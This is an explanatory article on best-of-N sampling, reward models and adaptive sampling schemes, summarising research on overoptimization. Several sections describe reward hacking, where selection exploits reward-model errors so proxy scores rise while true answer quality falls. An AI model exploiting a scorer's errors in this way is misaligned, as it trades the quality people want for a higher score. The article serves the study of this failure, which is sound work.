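# Adaptive Best-of-N Sampling and Overestimation in the Upper Tail of Reward Models

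## What are best-of-N sampling, reward models and adaptive sampling?

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The language model generates N responses to a prompt, a second model (the reward model) scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring response. The basic method uses the same N for every prompt, while adaptive sampling generates more responses for prompts where the scores suggest that further sampling could find a better one.

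A reward model is a learned approximation of human judgement, and it makes mistakes. Best-of-N returns only the highest-scoring response in each batch, so responses that the reward model overrates have a good chance of reaching the user, while those it underrates are discarded. Whether adaptive sampling makes this worse depends on what the scores mean, how fast the best score grows with N, and how far selection moves the output from what the language model would normally write.

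### How a reward model learns to score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect comparisons. In an example the survey takes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, two models were asked who the South African president was. One answered Jacob Zuma, and the other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check for recent changes. The annotator preferred the second answer. A training set holds many thousands of such pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

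The standard way to turn these pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%.

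A textbook that shares the survey's title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), sets out the training procedure. Developers take a pretrained language model and attach a small layer that outputs a single number. They run the prompt through it once with the chosen response $y_c$ and once with the rejected response $y_r$, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

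where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the function that turned score differences into probabilities above. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so most of the correction goes to pairs that the reward model has in the wrong order.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt would change neither the preference probabilities nor the loss, and the constant added can differ between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular method for training language models directly on preference pairs, states as a lemma that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. In practice one network scores all prompts, so the constants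 are not random, but nothing in the training objective makes them agree. Scoring a poem 3 and an answer to a tax question 2 therefore does not show that the poem is the better response. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, conclude that raw scores are not comparable across prompts and replace each score with its rank within the prompt, meaning the share of fresh responses that would score lower.

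Gaps between scores on the same prompt are easier to interpret than the scores themselves, because subtracting one score from another cancels the unknown constant. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, a one-point gap on any prompt means a 73% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring response. But that probability measures how reliably judges would agree, and they can agree almost unanimously about a trivial improvement. An adaptive scheme that moves samples between prompts based on raw scores therefore makes an extra assumption, that a point gained on one prompt is worth as much as a point gained on another.

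Some scorers avoid this problem. For mathematics and code, developers can train an outcome reward model on labels that mark each answer right or wrong. The model outputs an estimated probability of correctness, which has the same meaning on every prompt, although the estimate can be wrong.

### Proxy reward and true reward

Given a prompt $x$, best-of-N sampling draws $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently from the language model and returns the $y_i$ with the largest $r(x, y_i)$, without changing the model's weights. According to the textbook, "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query, often use related techniques. Best-of-N requires N generations for one answer, and *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that it may need as many as 10,000 samples to compete with retraining the model.

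The score $r(x, y)$ is the *proxy reward*, which stands in for the *true reward*, the quality people want. Experimenters can't observe the true reward directly for most tasks, so they measure it by checking answers, asking human judges, or scoring responses with a larger reward model. A response is *overestimated* when its proxy reward is higher than its true reward warrants, relative to other responses to the same prompt. The comparison has to be within a prompt because the zero point of each prompt's scores is arbitrary.

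The scores below come from the textbook's worked example, which has four responses to each of five prompts. Two of those prompts are shown here as A and B. The true rewards are invented for illustration, and the reward model makes exactly one mistake relative to them.

| Response | Proxy reward, prompt A | True reward, prompt A (supposed) | Proxy reward, prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
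| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Best-of-4 returns response 1 for prompt A and response 4 for prompt B. On prompt A this is a mistake, because response 4 is truly the best and best-of-N would have returned it if response 1 had not been sampled. The average score on prompt A is only 0.1 too high, but the whole error comes from response 1, which the reward model overestimates by 0.4. The winning scores of 0.9 on prompt A and 0.6 on prompt B also don't show that prompt A got the better answer, since adding 1 to all of prompt B's scores would fit the reward model's training data equally well.

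The *upper tail* is the rare, highest-scoring part of the distribution of scores over responses to one prompt, and the winner comes from it more often as N grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe this using percentiles in *Whether or Where?*. If $u$ is the fraction of the language model's responses that score below a given response, then $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw, while for the best of N it has density $N u^{N-1}$, which is concentrated near 1 when N is large. The winner comes from the top 1% of responses about 10% of the time with 10 samples, nearly half the time with 64, and almost always with 1,000. Developers usually grade reward models by their accuracy over ordinary pairs, which a fault confined to the top 1% of responses would hardly change, even though that fault could determine most of what a user sees at large N. When it does, true reward can fall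 while proxy reward keeps rising, which is called overoptimization or reward hacking.

### How slowly the best score grows

Suppose the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (the *spread*). The expected best score of N draws is then

$$\mu + \sigma E(N),$$

where $E(N)$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, the one with mean 0 and spread 1. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) uses this formula to predict what a larger N would bring, on the assumption that the upper part of the score distribution has a normal shape. There is a closed form for $E(N)$ only up to five draws, according to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), and beyond that one evaluates the integral

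$$E(N) = N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

numerically, with $\varphi$ the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the values up to N = 200, and the integral supplies the rest.

| N | Expected maximum, E(N) | Expected gain from one more draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.048 |
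| 32 | 2.07 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.0036 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.0003 |

The first ten samples raise the best score by about 1.5 spreads, the next ninety add 0.97, and the nine hundred after that add 0.73. $E(N)$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \log N}$, which grows very slowly. The last column multiplied by the spread is the *marginal gain*, the expected rise in the best proxy reward from drawing one more sample.

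Because raising N helps so little once N is large, extra samples are a poor substitute for a good scorer. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a model to choose between machine-learning programs, gives an example under idealised normal assumptions. A selector that identifies the better of two candidates 61.5% of the time needs 907 candidates to match one that is right 79.4% of the time and has only 8.

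Real scores are not exactly normal. Raman and colleagues plotted them for 12 pairings of a language model with a reward model and found mostly smooth distributions with a few peaks and sometimes a skew. The table therefore shows only the general pattern, and it is least reliable at large N, where the result depends on the shape of the far tail.

### Measuring selection pressure

Researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far selection has moved the output from what the language model would usually write, which a rising best score does not show. Each response has one probability of being returned by best-of-N and another of being written by the language model in a single draw. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over the responses that best-of-N returns. It is zero at N = 1, where there is no selection, and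 its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

For best-of-N there is a simple bound:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The right-hand side follows from the percentile density $N u^{N-1}$. Its logarithm is $\log N + (N-1)\log u$, and the average of $\log u$ over winning responses is $-1/N$. Many papers had used the expression as the exact KL divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound and that the true value can be much lower. Their example is a language model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. For any N, best-of-N can at most return the better output every time, which doubles its probability. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

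The gap comes from sampling the same response more than once, so it matters for short answers drawn from a small set and hardly at all for long free text. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. If $\delta$ is one in a billion and N is 1,000, this bound is about 0.002 nats.

The bound is 1.40 nats at N = 10, 3.62 at N = 100 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. Doubling N raises it by $\log 2 - 1/(2N)$, or about 0.69 nats unless N is small. Going from 100 to 200 samples therefore raises the bound about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, which takes ten times as many additional samples.

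### What adaptive sampling changes

With a fixed N, an easy prompt gets as many samples as a hard one. Adaptive sampling uses the scores to decide how many to draw, either by dividing a total budget unevenly over a batch of prompts or by sampling responses to one prompt until another no longer seems worth the compute. Raman and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two prompts and 50 samples. Each response earns a reward of 1 or 0, with a 95% chance of a 1 on the first prompt and a 5% chance on the second. If each prompt gets 25 samples, the best responses to the two prompts have an expected total reward of 1.72. Drawing 10 for each and then giving the other 30 to whichever prompt still lacks a success raises that to 1.87. With real reward models, *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) reports the same reward as fixed best-of-N with 15–35% fewer generations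 on average. Unlike the reward in the two-prompt example, which is correct by construction, this reward is the reward model's own score, so the result shows only that adaptive sampling reaches the same proxy reward with fewer generations.

Uneven sampling also puts more selection pressure on some prompts than on others. If one prompt receives 100 samples and another 10, the winner on the first comes from much further up the tail, and its samples are more likely to include a rare scoring error. The scores used to allocate samples also contain errors. In the table of scored responses, the spread is 0.24 on prompt A and 0.11 on prompt B, so a rule that favours wide spreads would give the extra samples to A. Correcting the one mistaken score reduces A's spread to 0.15, so much of the apparent benefit of sampling A further came from that error.

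When high scores lead to more sampling, errors in those scores may do the same, but they could also lead to less. In this example, the mistaken 0.9 makes prompt A look more variable, which is a reason to keep sampling, but few later responses will beat it, which is a reason to stop.

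## What happens to true quality as N grows?

In experiments, true reward usually rises over the first few samples as N grows. After that, the proxy reward keeps rising, while true reward has fallen in some cases, levelled off in others, and in a few was still far above its starting value at 8,192 samples per prompt. These experiments give every prompt the same N, but they matter for adaptive sampling, which moves different prompts to different points on this kind of curve.

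### A law for the rise and fall

Plotting true reward against N takes far more quality judgements than researchers can afford to collect from people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large reward model, called the gold model, and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and smaller reward models trained on those labels served as proxies. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion, and the language model that wrote the responses had 1.2 billion. The response with the higher gold score was always labelled as the better of the pair, so the proxies' errors came from their limited size and training data, not from disagreement among annotators.

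Gao and colleagues measured selection pressure by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which they computed as $\log N - (N-1)/N$. For best-of-N, the average gain in true reward over a single sample followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial slope, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the slope falls as $d$ grows. The slope at any point is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, at a value of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. It returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000. They then ran best-of-N with up to 60,000 samples, and the formula predicted the new results well.

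True reward peaks at a value of N called the *turnover point*, and more samples beyond that point lower true reward. The next table shows the shape of the law for an illustrative turnover point of 100.

| N | d | Gain as a share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 66% |
| 10 | 1.18 | 86% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 56% |

The curve is very flat around its peak when plotted against N. Drawing ten times too many samples reduces the gain by 8%, and eliminating it would take about five million samples. Under this law, a moderate overshoot mostly wastes compute.

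The turnover point is very sensitive to the coefficients, because it grows roughly as $e^{1 + (\alpha/2\beta)^2}$. It is about 18 when the ratio $\alpha/(2\beta)$ is 1.4, about 100 when the ratio is 1.9, and about 860 when it is 2.4. Two prompts whose coefficients differ by less than a factor of two can therefore have turnover points almost fifty times apart.

Both coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's parameter count, roughly logarithmically. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and reached higher true rewards. A larger language model gained less from selection because its responses were better to begin with, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies followed a different formula and used much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain.

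### How much the training data matters

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised true reward and reduced overoptimization. The comparisons had to be new, since training four times on the same data left the gold score unchanged.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer and larger models to find the missing rule. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. For each proxy, they found the N that gave the highest average true reward.

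That highest gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 57% for growth proportional to $M$. It fit only slightly better than $\log M$, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. A developer who wants to use a much larger N safely would therefore need far more preference data.

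Aouad and colleagues also derive this rate from a simple model. Suppose that true rewards follow a normal distribution with spread $\sigma$, and that the $M$ comparisons are the only information about them. Then no selection rule can gain more than

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. The first limit, $K$, holds even for a perfect scorer, because a small shift in the output can only buy a small gain. The second comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are possible answers to the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so selection can do no better than find the best of those $2pM$. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows as the square root of a logarithm, just as it does for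 the best score in a batch.

Once the KL divergence reaches about $\log(pM)$, the comparisons cannot support any further gain. In the model, the ideal proxy scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons. The average true reward of the selected responses then equals their average score, so more selection can never lower it, and true reward levels off. If a proxy instead overrates its top responses on average, more selection can lower true reward.

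The shape of the gold score distribution is another reason to expect true reward to flatten. Aouad and colleagues examined gold scores on four prompts and found a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones on all four. On prompts like these, even a perfect scorer would gain less from a large N than the normal formula predicts.

Both studies measure disagreement between two reward models, which may be smaller than the disagreement between a reward model and people because reward models can share mistakes. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want. One of their examples shows such a gap. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold model scored a response about potholes at 0.55 and the correct answer, a sponge, at 0.48.

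### Why more samples can make the answer worse

A fitted curve describes the fall in true quality but doesn't explain it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) explains it with a bound that applies to each prompt separately and depends on two properties of the prompt.

The reward error $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over ordinary single responses from the language model. The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how rare the good responses that a better policy would give are among the model's own responses, with a larger $C$ meaning they are rarer. If 1% of the model's responses are correct, and the better policy gives only those, in the same proportions, then $C$ is 100.

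The regret of best-of-N is the shortfall in its true reward compared with the better policy. Once N is large enough relative to $C$, and up to a constant factor, Huang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{R_{\max}\, C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows because selection concentrates on the reward model's errors.

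The second term follows from the percentile density $N u^{N-1}$, which never exceeds N. Best-of-N can therefore make a response at most N times as likely as in a single draw. The average squared error can be up to N times as large among winners as among ordinary responses, so the root-mean-square error can be up to $\sqrt{N}$ times as large.

For example, suppose that one response in a thousand is worthless but gets a score of 1, the highest of all, and that the reward model scores every other response correctly. The error $\varepsilon$ is only 0.03, and a single sample almost never returns the bad response. But best-of-N returns it whenever the batch contains it, which happens 63% of the time with a batch of 1,000 and more than 99% of the time with a batch of 5,000.

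Balancing the two terms gives a best N that grows roughly as $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. If good responses are eight times rarer on one prompt than on another, and the reward model is equally accurate on both, the best N is about four times larger for the first prompt. If good responses are equally common but the reward error is eight times larger on the first prompt, its best N is about a quarter as large. Hard prompts therefore justify extra samples only if the reward model is not also much less accurate on them.

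The bound is a worst case. Huang and colleagues prove that for some combinations of language model, reward model and true reward, the regret grows as $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors. In their construction, the errors are on responses so rare that only a large batch is likely to contain them. On other prompts, the errors may be spread harmlessly over ordinary responses, or the top scores may be accurate. In either case, true reward need not fall.

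For tasks where every answer is either right or wrong, the same paper gives a tighter result, in which the first term shrinks exponentially, as $e^{-N/C}$. If 10% of responses are correct, that factor is below 1% at N = 50. Increasing N further adds almost no benefit from finding a correct answer, while the possible harm from scoring errors keeps growing.

### Can true reward turn more than once?

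A developer who sees true reward start to fall would like to know whether it could recover later. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, address this by replacing each proxy score with its percentile $u$. Everything then depends on one function, $r_t(u)$, the true reward of the response at percentile $u$. The expected true reward of best-of-N is

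$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r_t(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

Raising N slightly shifts probability from responses scoring below the percentile $e^{-1/N}$ to those scoring above it. This cutoff is at about the 90th percentile for N = 10 and the 99th for N = 100. True reward stops rising when the responses that gain probability are, on average, no better than those that lose it. As N grows, whether another sample helps therefore depends on the true reward of a smaller fraction of top-scoring responses.

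Khalaf and colleagues' "inevitability of reward hacking" theorem covers selection methods in which a single parameter steadily shifts probability towards higher percentiles. The formal conditions are a strictly monotone likelihood ratio and a density whose logarithm responds more strongly to the parameter at higher percentiles. Best-of-N meets both. Under the theorem, the curve of true reward against the parameter either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, provided the true reward is bounded and non-negative.

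That allows four shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. The theorem only excludes curves with more than one turn, so despite its name, it does not make a fall inevitable.

Even that is too strong for an arbitrary true reward. Suppose that responses between the 40th and 70th percentiles of the proxy score are good, that those in the top 1% are also good, and that all the others are bad, with true rewards of 1 and 0. The expected true reward is then

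$$f(N) = 0.7^N - 0.4^N + 1 - 0.99^N.$$

True quality is 0.31 for one sample, 0.35 for two, 0.12 for ten and 0.63 for a hundred, so it rises, falls and then rises again.

The conclusion does hold when $r_t(u)$ turns at most once, because averaging with densities of the form $N u^{N-1}$ cannot create extra turns. This covers a reward model that ranks responses well up to some percentile and overrates those above it. True reward must then eventually fall if the very highest-scoring responses are worse than what a moderate N returns.

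### What the measured curves look like

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report the clearest recent falls in true reward in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, and selected among them with OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. They measured true reward by whether the selected answer was correct, using three benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks).

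| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

The peaks are slightly inflated because each is the best of ten values of N, chosen after the fact, but the falls are well outside the reported margins, which are at most 1.2 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy at N = 512 had fallen by nine-tenths from its peak. That loss is far steeper than the gentle decline in the illustration of the Gao law, so overshooting the best N can sharply reduce accuracy. With two small reward models from the newer Skywork-V2 family, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell, and both models performed worse than OASST.

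Huang and colleagues drew up to 8,192 samples per prompt from a different language model, Phi-3-Mini, and compared four reward models. The following table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to Phi-3-Mini without selection. The MMLU questions cover college mathematics and chemistry.

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
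| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Using OASST to pick the best of 8,192 samples on GSM8K gave worse answers than no selection. Using Llama-RM to pick from the same number of samples from the same language model brought large gains on every benchmark. Reward model size does not explain all of the difference, since Llama-RM beat the larger ArmoRM on MMLU and MATH, although the margins of error on MMLU are about six points.

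These numbers compare best-of-N with no selection, so they don't directly show whether accuracy had peaked at a smaller N. In the same experiment, Huang and colleagues also tested a gentler selection rule and tuned its strength for the best result. If 8,192 samples had gone far past the peak, the gentler rule should have done clearly better. It did with OASST on GSM8K, where it gained 0.9% while best-of-N lost 5.6%. With Llama-RM the two were practically equal on all three benchmarks (12.0% against 12.1%, 24.5% against 25.4%, and 41.5% against 41.7%), so true reward had probably levelled off or was still rising.

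Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) tested more combinations in *Best-of-Tails*, pairing three language models with four reward models on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH and raising N from 1 to 1,024. They also tested on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, using another reward model to supply the true reward. Accuracy generally rose at first and then fell back while the proxy reward kept climbing. In one of the exceptions, with Llama-3-3B as the language model and Llama-RM as the scorer on MMLU, plain best-of-N did as well as the rule that Hsu and colleagues had designed to prevent overoptimization.

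Khalaf and colleagues used much weaker proxies, and with some of them true quality clearly rose and then fell as N grew. They trained reward models of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. They also discuss a proxy that always disagrees with the true reward, for which it is best not to select at all.

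The strongest evidence for a fall in true quality therefore comes from small or weak reward models. The proxies in these experiments have at most about 8 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues found that overoptimization weakened as reward models grew. The results show that a fall can happen within a few hundred samples, but they don't reliably predict the N at which it would begin with a much larger reward model.

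The curves are also less reliable at their right-hand ends. Experimenters usually generate one large pool of responses per prompt and simulate best-of-N by drawing batches of N from it. When N equals the pool size, only one batch is possible. Aouad and colleagues used pools of 8,192 responses and values of N up to 8,192, so the last point on each curve is based on a single winning response for each of 128 prompts. Hsu and colleagues kept N at or below a quarter of their pool size, which reduces this problem.

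### What an average over prompts can hide

These curves all average over many prompts. Gao and colleagues also show what happened on a single prompt, the sponge riddle, as N grew, and the result is far from a smooth rise and fall.

| N | Selected response | Proxy reward | True reward (gold score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
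| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

This example uses one prompt and one sequence of samples, so much of the zigzag is luck. Averaging over repeated batches for the same prompt would smooth it. Averaging over different prompts would too, but it would also combine curves that may have different shapes.

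Even a perfect fit to the Gao law cannot show such differences between prompts. Suppose every prompt follows the law with its own coefficients. The average of $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ over prompts is then $d(\bar\alpha - \bar\beta d)$, where $\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\beta$ are the average coefficients. The average therefore follows the same law exactly, whether true quality peaks at the same N for every prompt or at very different ones.

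Averaging over prompts can hide a large decline on some of them. Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally common and both have $\alpha = 1$. On the first kind, true reward peaks at N = 10. On the second, $\beta$ is zero and true reward never falls. The average over both kinds rises until about N = 740, by which point the first kind has lost its entire gain.

The next table uses the same example to show how dividing samples unevenly can affect the results. It compares three ways to allocate 750 samples across one prompt of each kind.

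| Samples for the prompt that peaks at 10 | Samples for the prompt that never turns over | Average gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 375 | 375 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 740 | 1.48 |
| 740 | 10 | 0.59 |

In this invented example, the right uneven split raises the average gain by a quarter compared with an equal split, and the wrong one halves it. Hsu and colleagues found that real prompts differ too, with the shape of the upper tail of proxy scores varying widely across 500 AlpacaFarm prompts. Telling the two kinds of prompt apart requires some knowledge of true reward, which is normally unavailable when a sampling rule runs. Huang and colleagues warn that the turnover point may be impossible to know in practice, especially for an individual prompt.

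## How do adaptive schemes decide where to spend samples?

Most adaptive schemes estimate the marginal gain in some form and differ in how they estimate it and what they compare it with. Let $z$ be the best proxy reward so far on a prompt, and $R$ the proxy reward of a fresh response. Another sample helps only if $R$ beats $z$, so its expected gain is

$$\mathbb{E}[(R - z)_+],$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. With a fixed budget, the next sample should go to the prompt where this gain is largest. A stopping rule instead compares the gain with the cost of a sample, and stops when the cost is higher.

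For normally distributed scores with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the gain equals

$$\sigma\, g\!\left(\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad g(k) = \varphi(k) - k\,(1 - \Phi(k)).$$

The function $g$ drops quickly, from 0.40 at $k = 0$ to 0.083 at 1, 0.0085 at 2 and 0.0004 at 3. Schemes therefore draw more samples when the scores are widely spread and fewer when the best score is already high. Adding a constant to every score raises $z$ and $\mu$ equally, so the general level of the scores has no effect. In practice nobody knows the distribution when sampling starts, and which scores matter depends on how each scheme estimates it.

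### Moving a fixed budget between prompts

Raman and colleagues designed AdaBoN for a batch of $K$ prompts with an average budget of $B$ samples each. It has four steps:

1. Draw $d$ responses to every prompt and score them.
2. Estimate each prompt's distribution of scores from its $d$ scores.
3. For each prompt, simulate further draws from the estimated distribution to find the expected best score after $j$ more samples, for every possible $j$.
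4. Hand out the remaining $(B-d)K$ samples one at a time, each to the prompt where the next one raises the expected best score most.

The simulation in step 3 needs no calls to the language model, which only has to generate two rounds of responses, each in parallel.

Apart from simulation error, the greedy procedure in Step 4 is optimal for the estimated distributions because a small gain now never leads to a larger one later. The expected gain from a prompt's next draw is $\mathbb{E}[(R - z)_+]$, and $z$ never falls as samples accumulate, so each prompt's expected gains decrease. Taking the largest available gain each time therefore gives the largest total. Raman and colleagues prove that the expected total is concave in the number of samples for any distribution with a finite mean.

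The proof concerns proxy reward, for which the marginal gain from increasing N is never negative. AdaBoN therefore spends its whole budget, even if every prompt is already past its turnover point, the N beyond which true reward falls.

The two-prompt example from the first section shows why a second stage helps. Responses score 1 or 0, and they succeed 95% of the time on the first prompt and 5% on the second. With an equal split, the second prompt fails with probability $0.95^{25} = 0.28$. In a two-stage scheme, the second prompt still has no success 60% of the time after ten samples per prompt, but it then receives the remaining 30, which cuts its chance of failure to $0.95^{40} = 0.13$. Both prompts have the same spread, 0.22, so spread could not have guided this choice. More samples can't improve the first prompt's result after one success, because 1 is the highest possible score.

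The allocation in that example follows a simple hand-written rule. On real scores, AdaBoN instead uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small normal curve on each score observed. To simulate a draw, it picks one of the $d$ observed scores at random and adds normal noise with spread $h = \hat\sigma d^{-1/5}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the spread of the observed scores. With 90 scores, $h$ is about $0.41\hat\sigma$.

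Simulated draws that beat the best score mostly start from scores close to it. The scheme therefore gives more samples to a prompt when its scores are widely spread and several lie just below the best one. When the best score is far ahead of the others, further gains look less likely because only one simulated draw in 90 starts from it. However, the gap also increases $\hat\sigma$, which makes further gains look more likely.

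In the two-prompt example, using the kernel estimate would often send the samples to the wrong prompt. If all ten samples on the second prompt fail, the observed spread is zero, so every simulated draw is also zero and so is the estimated gain. If the first prompt has had even one failure, the kernel noise produces simulated scores above 1, which no response can earn, and that prompt gets all 30 samples. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel estimate may not suit reward models with discrete scores.

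Spread alone is a poor guide for continuous scores too. Raman and colleagues found that dividing the second-stage samples in proportion to each prompt's spread did no better than an equal split. One likely reason is that this rule shifts too few samples to the prompts with wider spread. Suppose two prompts have normal scores, one has twice the spread of the other, each already has 90 samples, and 60 remain. The proportional rule gives 40 to the prompt with the wider spread and 20 to the other. The greedy rule gives all 60 to the first prompt, because its marginal gain is still larger even after it receives them.

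Skew is another reason, because a long tail of bad responses widens the spread without making better responses any more likely. For one of the 12 pairings of language model and reward model, most prompts had scores skewed this way, and splitting the samples equally was close to optimal.

In the main experiments, $K$ is 5, $B$ is 120 and $d$ is 90, so AdaBoN uses three-quarters of the budget before adapting. A prompt can receive between 90 and 240 samples. The corresponding bound on KL divergence ranges from 3.5 to 4.5 nats, which limits how unevenly AdaBoN can apply selection pressure in this setting.

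AdaBoN maximises the sum of raw scores over prompts. Adding a constant to every score on one prompt would not change the allocation, but doubling every score would double that prompt's marginal gains and draw samples to it, even though the ranking of its responses would be the same.

### Predicting far beyond the observed scores

Well above the best observed score, a kernel estimate falls off like a normal curve with standard deviation $h$. With 90 observed scores, the predicted best score for very large $j$ therefore grows about two-fifths as fast as it would under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. This matters little for AdaBoN, which extrapolates from 90 samples to at most 240, but it would matter for a scheme that uses a few dozen scores to predict the best of thousands.

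Li, Qian and Mou propose such a scheme, Scaling-Law Guided search, in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They fit a normal distribution to the top scores only and leave the shape of the rest free. In their experiments the fit uses the top tenth of the scores. If $m_{\text{top}}$ and $s_{\text{top}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of those scores, standard formulas for a truncated normal distribution give

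$$\hat\sigma = 2.43\, s_{\text{top}}, \qquad \hat\mu = m_{\text{top}} - 1.755\,\hat\sigma.$$

The predicted best of N is $\hat\mu + \hat\sigma E(N)$, where $E(N)$ is the expected maximum from the first section. For N = 1,000 this works out to $m_{\text{top}} + 3.6\, s_{\text{top}}$, so the prediction rises with both the level and the spread of the top scores.

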